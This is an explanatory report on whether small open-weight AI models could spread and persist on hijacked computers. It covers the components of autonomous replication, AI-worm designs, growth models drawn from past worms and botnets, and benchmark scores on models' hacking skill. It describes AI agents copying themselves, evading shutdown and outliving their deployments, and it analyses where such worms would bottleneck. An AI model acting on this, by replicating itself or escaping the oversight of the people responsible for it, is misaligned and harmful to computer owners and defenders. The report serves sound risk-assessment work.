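# Can small open AI models keep themselves running on hijacked computers?

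## What would it take for an AI model to live on hijacked computers?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that an operator can order to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Both have existed for decades, and in both the spreading program follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether an AI model could work out for itself how to find vulnerable computers, break into them, start copies of itself there and continue without anyone in charge. The question matters most for models that anyone can download, because no company can switch them off, and for small models, because more computers could run them.

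### What a copy consists of

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters in billions (B). Here, "small" means up to about 40B parameters, and "mid-sized" means up to about 130B.

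A program that spreads between computers has to cross a network and fit into the memory of each new machine, so its size matters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters (27B) takes up about 27 gigabytes, while a conventional worm is usually far smaller. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, also generally needs a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once, with enough memory to hold the model's weights.

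A model on its own only turns input text into output text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that connects it to tools. The model and harness together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an agent works. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the agent gets stuck.

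An agent's record of what it has tried and found is in the growing text it works from, not in the weights. A new copy on another machine therefore starts without that record unless the original copy passes some of it on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program of this kind built and tested at Palisade Research, lists three things that an agent must copy for this reason: the weights, the harness and the prompt. The new machine also has to run the inference software. The weights alone are a file, about 119 gigabytes for the 122B model in the experiment, and can't run without the rest.

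*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains why someone might use a worm that contains an AI model despite its size. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, which are methods of using particular software flaws, and it stops once computer owners patch those flaws. A worm with a model could study each target, work out an attack that suits it, and try something else if the first attempt fails, so patching one flaw would still leave it other ways in. But it would also need GPUs and gigabytes of space, and much of the uncertainty about the idea is over whether the adaptability is worth those requirements.

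### Where the idea comes from

The paper by Kinniment and colleagues also contains the first careful definition of the ability behind this worry, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its weights and harness on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

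Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 definition deliberately does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a leak or theft, when the system might already have access to its weights. This is normally the case with downloadable models, so the definition fits them rather well even though it was written with closed models in mind. The threshold mattered to them because copies outside human control make a system's potential harm hard to bound. An assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time.

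*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) dates the original proposal to July 2023. It notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interpreted the proposal more offensively, with more weight on exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving unaided as long as no human steps in to stop the model. METR released its "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

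AI companies added autonomous replication to their safety policies, then reduced its role. By the same account, Anthropic's policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Such policies bind only the company that adopts them, so they don't restrict models published by others.

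### The chain of conditions

The 2023 definition describes an agent that earns money and rents servers. An agent that hijacks computers doesn't need to do either, but it has to break into them. For each new copy, all of the following have to happen.

1. Find a suitable host (a host is any computer or device on a network). The agent must be able to reach it, it must have a weakness the agent can use, and it must have the memory and processing power to run the model. Plenty of hosts meet one of these requirements.
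2. Break in. This often takes two stages: first the ability to run any command at all on the host, then full administrative control.
3. Place and start a working copy. The test of success is that the model on the new host answers when something queries it.
4. Stay there, through restarts and repairs and the attentions of an owner who wonders why the machine has become slow. This is persistence.
5. Have the copy do all of this again. A replica that answers questions but cannot attack the next host is a dead end, and Air and colleagues accordingly count a responding replica and a continuing chain as separate achievements.

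The first condition gets the least attention and may be the hardest to meet. Air and colleagues gave their agent the name of its target, and they suspect that finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable and can be exploited would be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues describe a design that partly avoids the hardware requirement by letting a hijacked device too weak to run the model send its queries to a hijacked machine that can. This lets the worm spread to more devices, but a weak device can't use the model if it loses contact with every machine running it.

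Because every condition must hold, the chances multiply. Write $s$ for the chance that one attempt ends in a copy which can itself continue:

$$s = p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{break in}} \times p_{\text{start}} \times p_{\text{continue}}$$

where each $p$ is the chance of getting through that step given success at the ones before it. Take some invented numbers. If three of the steps work 90% of the time and the fourth works 5% of the time, $s$ is about 3.6%. Make the three good steps perfect and $s$ only rises to 5%. The worst step sets a ceiling that no amount of skill elsewhere can lift, and if one step never works then neither does the whole.

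Persistence enters differently, through time. A copy that survives longer gets to make more attempts. If it makes $n$ attempts on average before somebody removes it, then the average number of new working copies it leaves behind, its reproduction number, is roughly

$$R = n \times s$$

The population dies out if $R$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With $s$ at 3.6%, ten attempts per copy give an $R$ of 0.36, and an outbreak that starts from one copy ends after about 1.6 copies on average, counting the first. A hundred attempts per copy give an $R$ of 3.6, so the population grows, at least until suitable hosts run short and $p_{\text{find}}$ drops. The success rate per attempt therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the population grows, because growth also depends on how many attempts each copy makes before the owner cleans the machine. A laboratory success rate estimates $s$,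 or more often only part of $s$, and doesn't measure $n$, the number of attempts per copy.

### Why passing one step does not establish the rest

Most tests cover the steps one at a time. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, and then divides each of these into smaller tasks. The institute cautions that a model may be able to do all of these tasks and still fail to replicate, though one that cannot do them probably cannot replicate.

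When a step is tested separately, a person first puts the right files in place and supplies the passwords. In an uninterrupted run, the agent has to work with whatever its earlier steps left behind. It must carry a password from one stage to the next, in a prompt already full of old output, on a machine nobody prepared for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same point about loss of control in general in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where they say a system would have to combine several abilities, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Only an end-to-end test, in which one run must get from break-in to working copy, measures whether an agent can combine the abilities it needs, and it does so only for the steps that the experimenters did not do themselves.

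The first half of the institute's inference, from failure to safety, is sounder but has two weaknesses. First, a failed test applies only to the agent tested. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their evaluations put no upper bound on the risk from a model, since other people may connect the same model to a different harness or train it further. Second, failure at a component matters only if the route in question needs that component. RepliBench includes a task in which the agent must fool a financial company's identity check, but a program that steals its computing power never faces such a check.

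### What changes when the weights are public

Users can reach a closed model's weights only through the developer's service. A worm that relied on such a model would have to send every decision through the company's servers, where staff could spot the pattern and ban the account. All copies of the worm would then lose access to the model at once. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, this removes the account, the logs, the content filter, and the provider who could withdraw access.

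Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Websites that host models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but copies survive on private disks and other sites.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI system replicates reliably, monitoring its calls to a company's service and shutting down servers stop being effective. With an open model, defenders can't rely on that monitoring even before the program first copies itself. Shutting down machines can still help, because each copy runs on a physical machine whose owner can unplug it. But there is no central point that defenders can remove to stop all the copies at once, so they have to find the machines and clean them.

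Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has an open model's file can alter the weights that produce those refusals. Doing so sometimes makes the model less capable, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes, and the effect is hard to predict for the largest models. Tse and colleagues add that further training for innocent purposes can accidentally weaken refusals, and that once somebody posts an altered version, anyone can use it. An official release's refusals are therefore weak evidence of how a modified copy inside a worm would behave.

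Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, which is a reason to read this judgement with some care but not to dismiss it. Tse and colleagues do think openness increases deliberate misuse. The two positions are compatible because a self-replicating program could start through either loss of control or deliberate misuse.

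### Two ways it could start

In the first route, a person releases the agent. Air and colleagues observe that criminals and state-aligned groups already have reasons to want such a tool, as they do with ordinary self-spreading malware. This route requires comparatively little of the model, because the person picks it, removes its refusals, writes the prompt that every later copy will inherit, and provides the first computer. The agent must follow instructions well enough to get through the chain, without help after the first hop, but it doesn't need to want to survive or multiply. The route therefore requires what is usually called capability (whether the model can do something if it tries) but not propensity (whether it would try without being told), since a person gives the instruction.

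In the second route, an agent that somebody deployed for another purpose begins to copy itself on its own initiative. This depends on the model's propensity to do so as well, and the agent faces several obstacles that a human releaser would have removed. Nobody has stripped the model's safety training for this purpose. The agent has to be running somewhere with network access and permission to execute commands, and it has to escape its supervisors. It must also write the instructions for its copies, or they will have no reason to continue. A closed model would also have to smuggle out or recreate its own weights and find hardware big enough for them. A small open model mostly avoids those last two problems, since its weights are on public websites and fit on one GPU. This is a good argument that openness helps the second route too, but so far it only shows that openness removes obstacles.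 Tse and colleagues report a lack of evidence that anything has come of removing them.

Training AI agents for long tasks could favour self-preservation without anyone intending it, because an agent does better at a long task the longer it keeps running and the more resources it controls. Air and colleagues, who make this argument, acknowledge that current systems may have no lasting motivation of this kind. Agents could also keep running without such a motivation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, describes agents that acquire the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power and outlive the job they were deployed for. The company believes it has retired them, but they keep consuming resources and taking actions for which it may still be responsible, and no single party has the authority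 to shut them all down.

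## What do past worms and botnets show about spreading and lasting?

Programs with no ability to reason have been spreading across other people's computers since at least 1988, and some have stayed there for years. They found a host, broke in, started a copy and repeated the process by following a few fixed instructions, so a program doesn't need intelligence to spread or to last. Where and why these programs stopped matters for the AI case, because a model would have to do better at those points to justify its size.

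### How fast fixed code can spread

The Morris worm, written by Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, was the first worm many people had heard of. It got loose on the evening of 2 November 1988. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it exploited flaws in utility programs on one family of Unix systems, reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal work for many days. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) puts the Internet at the time at 60,000 computers, and *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that at least one in 20 caught it, or at least 3,000 machines. The worm kept reinfecting machines until some were running so many copies that they could do no other work. This made it hard for administrators to miss, and they spent at least a day fighting it.

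Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than earlier worms. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted in a single network packet. An infected host sent that packet to one random address after another without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 hosts and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

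Two of their measurements are enough to explain the speed. In the early phase each infected host sent about 4,000 probes per second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses of the kind it probed, and some 75,000 of them led to a vulnerable machine, so the chance $s$ that a single probe succeeded was about 1 in 57,000. With $r$ attempts per second from each host, the population doubles in a time

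$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{r\,s} \approx \frac{0.693}{4000 \times 0.0000175} \approx 10 \text{ seconds}$$

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. A slightly larger vulnerable population would account for the difference, and the team thinks the true number was larger. Almost every probe failed, but Slammer could still spread quickly because each failed probe used only one packet.

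Growth of this kind slows down without anybody's help. If $a$ is the share of vulnerable hosts that already have the worm, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = r\,s\,a\,(1-a)$$

The factor $1-a$ accounts for the growing share of probes that land on hosts the worm already occupies. It makes the growth curve S-shaped, exponential at first and flat at the end. Slammer fell below this curve after about three minutes, when it was sending some 55 million probes a second worldwide and many networks couldn't carry any more.

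Defenders acted too late to slow the worm. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002 and Microsoft had already published a patch, but tens of thousands of owners hadn't installed it. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, even on a Saturday, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable host.

### Running out of hosts

Conficker, a Windows worm that researchers first detected in November 2008, also seems to have run short of new machines to infect, but after two years instead of ten minutes. It first spread through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Its creators soon added other routes, such as infected USB sticks. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of records of infected machines in 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end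 of 2010, long after all the patches were out, and tended to peak earlier in countries where the worm had grown faster. According to the paper, the worm had most likely reached nearly all the machines it could infect.

Conficker's peak number of infections per broadband subscriber varied about a hundredfold between countries. Much of that variation correlated with a country's level of computer development and its use of unlicensed software. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. Patching protected those who patched, but Conficker persisted on the large and fairly predictable share of computers that went unpatched.

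In 2016, Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers. At first it spread only by trying 62 factory-set usernames and passwords on devices at random addresses, without using any software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it for seven months through a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses where all incoming traffic was recorded. Mirai had 834 devices within a minute of its start on 1 August, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The paper gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but the counts don't fit any steady doubling, because growing from 11,000 to 64,500 took most of a day and is only about two and a half doublings.

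The population then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Most were weak and scanned for new victims at under 250 bytes a second. Together they still sent 623 gigabits a second at a single website that September.

In late November some of Mirai's operators added an attack on a flaw in home routers, which briefly doubled the botnet to 600,000 infections. The gain lasted only while the flaw stayed open. Deutsche Telekom soon updated its customers' routers remotely, and by 10 December the European networks that had suddenly appeared among the worst infected had dropped back. By late February 2017 about 100,000 infections remained worldwide. A handful of networks accounted for much of the longer decline. Telefónica Colombia alone lost 38,589 infections, 98.5% of its total, which suggests that some network operators had stepped in.

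### How long infections last

Restarting an infected device, such as a camera, removed Mirai, but the device still had its factory password, so another copy could get in. The botnet presumably held its size because new copies kept replacing the ones that were lost.

Conficker's copies stayed where they were. A coalition of companies and researchers took over its control addresses early in 2009, and its authors eventually abandoned it, so the later records show what becomes of a worm that nobody directs. Asghari and colleagues describe the decline after the peak as exponential:

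$$\text{bots}(t) = H\,e^{-\gamma\,(t - t_P)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of infections at the peak, $t_P$ is the time of the peak and $\gamma$ is the rate of decline per week. The median $\gamma$ across countries was 0.009, so infections fell by 37% a year and took about a year and a half to halve. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

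Earlier counts are less certain. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* puts infections at well over 6 million one year after April 2009. Such counts usually rest on network addresses, and one infected computer can appear under many addresses because some internet providers change their customers' addresses daily. Asghari and colleagues note that the error can reach a factor of ten within days. They avoided most of it by counting addresses within single hours, which is accurate enough to measure rates of decline but doesn't give the total number of infected computers.

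Conficker declined no faster in countries with national clean-up centres than elsewhere (the test for a difference gave p = 0.54). Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up these centres to alert internet providers to infected customers and help those customers remove the infection. The providers may have decided that a worm no one controlled wasn't worth the cost of calling customers. If so, they were probably mistaken, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet of 2014, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

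Of these programs, Conficker is the closest precedent for one that keeps running with nobody in charge. Its creators lost control of most of it in early 2009, but it kept growing for more than a year and a half.

### What a takedown removes

Most botnets need orders, and defenders usually attack the servers that send them. Conficker's infected machines looked for instructions each day at 250 newly generated web addresses. The worm's operators had to register only one of these, while defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and the Conficker Working Group, which included Microsoft and the bodies that administer web addresses, began to register or block each day's addresses in advance. The group made two mistakes in March 2009, which let the operators update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. In April they used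 the botnet to push fake anti-virus software, which close to a million people bought. Police in several countries arrested people connected with that scheme in 2011. The group's control of the addresses cut the operators off from most of their botnet, but the worm remained on the machines.

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 are larger, and many of their devices are cheap Android boxes for streaming television. Their operators use them to flood websites with traffic, commit advertising fraud and sell "residential proxies". The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* explains that these proxies route a stranger's traffic through somebody's home connection, so that it seems to come from there.

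Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit in New York against the botnet's unidentified operators. BadBox 2.0 had by then compromised over 10 million devices. Google's researchers had uncovered it with the security companies HUMAN Security and Trend Micro. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways the malware reached a device: it came pre-installed, the device downloaded it when first switched on, or the owner installed it with an app from an unofficial shop. It was therefore hardly a worm, and its size is evidence about how botnets last but not much evidence about how they spread. SecurityWeek describes earlier efforts to cut off the operators' income by closing the advertising accounts behind the fraud and updating Google's malware scanner to recognise the malware's behaviour. In January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking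 for the people responsible.

Kimwolf broke into its devices over the network. According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the operation began in August 2024 under the name Aisuru and moved to TV boxes in about August 2025. By December the Chinese research group XLab had counted more than 1.8 million devices, according to ThaiCERT's *New "Kimwolf" Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), and in January 2026 Krebs on Security, a news site on computer crime, put the figure above 2 million. CyberScoop attributes the rapid growth to the operators' discovery that they could misuse residential proxy networks to reach devices inside people's homes, which a router would normally shield from the Internet.

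Defenders went after Kimwolf's control servers in December 2025, and its developers responded within weeks by changing the malware. Closing the route it used to infect devices seems to have hurt it more. In January 2026 Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy providers, published its findings on the method, and dozens of providers then fixed their networks. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that this helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces. In March the US Justice Department, working with Canada and Germany, seized web addresses and servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together the four had compromised more than 3 million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

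In July 2026, the FBI also seized hundreds of web addresses from NetNut, a proxy company that it held responsible for Popa, a botnet of TV boxes. That same year, Google dismantled much of IPIDEA, one of the world's largest proxy networks. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that this took millions of devices out of criminals' reach.

In late October 2026 Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor itself and sold access to criminals. Google also took down these criminals' control addresses, and expects this to cut them off from at least 10 million more devices they had infected by other means.

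Google's takedown of the Android TV botnet did not clean the infected boxes. *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (IntelFusions, 2026) explains that the backdoor is part of the software the box ships with, and returns at the next restart if the owner removes it. *Google takes down a massive Android TV botnet* (Bonggolto, 2026) warns that the infected boxes remain dangerous. Anyone who gained control of the servers that the boxes take orders from could presumably start using them again.

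### Rivals on the same devices

If one criminal can break into a device, others usually can too. Mirai shut down competing malware on each device it infected, including other versions of itself. After its author published the code at the end of September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 unconnected groups of control servers, which suggests that several operators were using the same code. The group behind the first famous attacks dominated until early October, but two newer groups had replaced it by the middle of the month. Some operators also used their botnets to attack each other, and Mirai devices attacked 47 of the 484 control servers in the study.

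Botnet operators still try to take over each other's botnets. In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot that, according to Krebs on Security, indicated they had got into the control panel of another botnet, BadBox 2.0. If so, they had a way to reach millions of TV boxes without infecting any of them.

### What reasoning could add

Each time these worms and botnets spread sharply, a person had found a new way to break into computers, then written and released the attack. Mirai could not have found the router flaw that doubled its size, nor could Kimwolf have found that proxy networks gave access to home networks. A program with a model inside might do some of this work itself, on the spot, against a target its author had never seen. This is the advantage Guan and colleagues have in mind.

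How much it would be worth is harder to say, and I know of no direct comparison to settle it.

Mirai's variants suggest that adapting matters less when millions of devices share the same old weakness. Of the 33 groups running them, the one with the most traffic to its control servers hardly changed its code, while a group that kept extending its password list ranked 19th. Conficker also did well for years by exploiting holes that Microsoft had already patched.

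Computers that can run a model are much scarcer than cameras or TV boxes. A worm that carries a model would therefore run out of machines with any single weakness sooner, and the ability to try other attacks would matter more to it than it did to Mirai.

### What it would cost

A 27B model at one byte per parameter is about 70 million times the size of Slammer. It takes 36 minutes to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits per second. In that time, a Slammer host with the same connection could in principle have sent more than 60 million probes. The comparison is a little unfair, since a probe is much less than a planned attack, but it shows how many lost attempts the model's success rate has to make up for.

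If each copy made one serious attempt an hour, including transfer (an invented figure), and every attempt worked, the population would double in about 42 minutes. That is close to the 37 minutes of Code Red, a worm that infected 359,000 hosts in 2001. If one attempt in ten worked, doubling would take about seven hours. A reasoning worm could be slow at each step and still grow quickly by human standards, but only with a success rate thousands of times higher than Slammer's. Defenders would also have time to act, because the filters that came an hour too late for Slammer would have come early in an outbreak that doubles every seven hours.

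Fixed code is also predictable, which helps both attackers and defenders. Its author can test it and expect the same behaviour on every host of the same type. Slammer's author still made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so each copy could only probe part of the Internet. A model can make a different mistake on each host, and nobody can check for all of them beforehand.

Defenders have relied heavily on predictable patterns in worms and botnets. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and block, Antonakakis and colleagues could count Mirai's devices because each probe carried a number equal to the address it was sent to, and the Conficker Working Group knew in advance which addresses the worm would contact each day. Attacks that a model writes anew for each target would have fewer such patterns, although copying tens of gigabytes to every new host would itself be fairly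 conspicuous.

Seizing control servers would also be much less effective, since a copy that runs its own model needs no orders. Defenders would have to clean the infected machines, and Conficker's cleanup rate was only 37% a year. That rate is probably too pessimistic here, because Conficker was small, by then did nothing that its hosts' owners would notice, and gave their internet providers little reason to care. A model that fills a graphics processor's memory and keeps the processor busy would be more like the Morris worm, which slowed machines so much that administrators began removing it within hours.

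## How good are open models at finding and breaking into computers?

A worm that carries a model is slow to copy and makes few attempts, so a large share of those attempts must succeed. Tests of hacking skill give the best estimates of how often the break-in step might succeed, but most published results are for models far too big to fit on one graphics processor.

### What the tests ask a model to do

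Capture-the-flag puzzles are a traditional exercise for people training in computer security. The designer hides a secret string (the flag) behind a deliberate weakness, which the player has to exploit to read the flag. In an easy puzzle, the flag might be on a website's administrator page, with a mistake in the login check that lets a stranger in. Unlike an attacker on the Internet, the player always knows that a way in exists. Cybench is a widely used collection of these puzzles.

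Other tests use flaws that people have already found in real software. CyberGym has over a thousand of them. In the usual set-up, described in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets the source code of an old version of a program and a short description of the flaw. It then has to produce an input that crashes this version but not the repaired one. If the program reads images, for example, the agent has to make an image file that crashes it.

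An agent that can crash a program is still far from controlling the computer it runs on. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests more of the steps in between. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and agents earn credit for each stage between reaching the faulty code and running any code they like. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications that have known critical flaws.

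Tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, come closest to a real attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network with about 20 hosts. The agent starts with access to the network and works through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its score is the number of steps it completes.

Scores depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start, so results from tests that give different hints can't really be compared. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given their public descriptions, and 7% without them.

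### Where small models stand

The table below compares recent scores. The closed-model figures come partly from *Section 3*, a summary of what Anthropic reported about its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September announcement; and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. A dash means that none of these works gives a score.

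| Test | Small open models | Leading open model | Best closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | – | – | 100% on 35 tasks (Claude Mythos Preview) | *Section 3* |
| CVE-Bench | – | – | 93% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* |
| CyberGym | 70% of runs on ten tasks (Qwen, 27B and 35B) | – | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | García-Carrasco and colleagues; *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* |
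| ExploitBench | – | 32% (Kimi K3) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | UK AISI / CAISI; OpenAI |
| The Last Ones | – | step 17 of 32 on average (Kimi K3) | step 28.5 on average (top US models, July 2026) | UK AISI / CAISI |

Closed models have saturated Cybench and ExploitBench, so these tests can no longer distinguish between the best models. CVE-Bench is nearly saturated, although the best agent in its original study solved at most 13% of the tasks. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, but by July four publicly released closed models had, the best in seven of ten attempts. In *Cochise* (2026), two frontier models each took over a simulated Windows network completely in three of five runs, with only a minimal harness. The network resembles that of a badly maintained small business.

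AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed models, with their safeguards disabled, solved the hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

A test that is too easy for GPT-6 Astra could still be useful for assessing a 27B model, but developers seldom publish results from such tests. The survey found no cybersecurity scores for Indian models or for others of comparable scale, so the CyberGym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues is unusually helpful. They ran seven small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4B to 35B parameters, on ten CyberGym tasks. They tested some models in several numerical formats, for a total of twelve configurations, and ran each configuration three times on every task.

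The 70% in the table overstates the small models' ability. Almost any input solves two of the ten tasks. Across all configurations, the models succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones. The 4B and 9B models solved none of the harder tasks. The 27B models improved with each generation. The oldest succeeded in one of its twelve runs on these tasks, the next in four, and the newest in four or eight, depending on the format. The newest model's score of four is probably too low, because seven of those twelve runs hit the two-hour time limit.

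The models were much better at understanding a flaw than at exploiting it. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the model named the faulty function and correctly explained what was wrong with it. The failed runs went wrong later, when the model had to build a file that met all the format's requirements. On one task, a 27B model submitted 243 different files before its time ran out, all with the same wrong first byte.

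Retrying the same target also helped less than one might expect. Among runs that submitted anything, nearly half succeeded with the first file, but from the third file onward, each attempt succeeded about 3% of the time. The number of attempts $n$ in the formula for an outbreak's growth should therefore mainly count attempts on new hosts, since a copy that retries the same host mostly repeats what it has already tried.

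An 8B model did worse still at actual break-ins. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), it attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice machine and succeeded at about 11% of 55 tasks over three runs. It succeeded consistently only on two services where the way in was obvious. The paper describes its unaided hacking ability as weak. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), by contrast, every agent set-up got into the same machine.

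### What the largest open models can do

The leading open models are much bigger than 130B parameters, so their results are at best a guide to what smaller ones may do later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, reached about step 11 of The Last Ones before it stalled. It isn't clear whether it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A month later, Kimi K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

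Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever reaching the final stage, where an attacker can run any code. The best closed models at the time reached that stage on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar limit in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified success on the company's hardest set of tasks.

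By October, open models had improved since their failures in July. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete, working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, which revealed the flaws. Epoch AI puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones on such skills.

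### The Fudan study of 300 servers

An experiment led by Fudan University in Shanghai bears more directly on whether an agent could spread than any of these benchmarks, because the agents had to get into a server over a network without hints. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models against 300 servers. They chose 30 real flaws, catalogued between 2015 and 2025, that let an outsider run code on the machine. Each flaw appeared on ten servers. Five of these also ran one secure service, and the other five also ran three secure services, so the agent had to work out which service had the flaw.

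The agent received only its own address, the server's address and an instruction to gain access. It had a standard set of security tools, which included ready-made attacks for many known flaws. An attempt succeeded if the agent got a working connection that let it run commands on the server. It failed if the agent reached a preset limit first, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each model had three attempts at each server, and the researchers counted the server as penetrated if at least one succeeded.

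| Model | Servers with one secure service | Servers with three secure services |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (best closed) | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (best open) | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The last three rows are the models with a stated size below 130B, and only Qwen3-32B counts as small. Their rates range from less than a fifth to about two fifths of the best closed model's. Adding secure services lowered the 19 models' rates by less than three percentage points on average, but Qwen3-32B's fell by 12, the largest drop. Luo and colleagues observed many runs in which a model spent its time on a secure service and never got to the vulnerable one. A real server may run many services with no usable flaw in any of them, so this weakness could matter a good deal outside the laboratory.

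A model's size alone is a poor predictor of its penetration rate. Qwen3-32B had a higher rate than the much larger Qwen3-235B on the simpler servers (29.3% against 21.3%) but a lower one on the busier servers. Scores on a general test of ability predicted penetration rates better, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones.

A penetration rate from this study overstates the chance that a single attempt works, because a server counted if any of three attempts succeeded. If a model penetrated a share $q$ of the servers, its average success rate per attempt, $p$, must satisfy

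$$\frac{q}{3} \le p \le q$$

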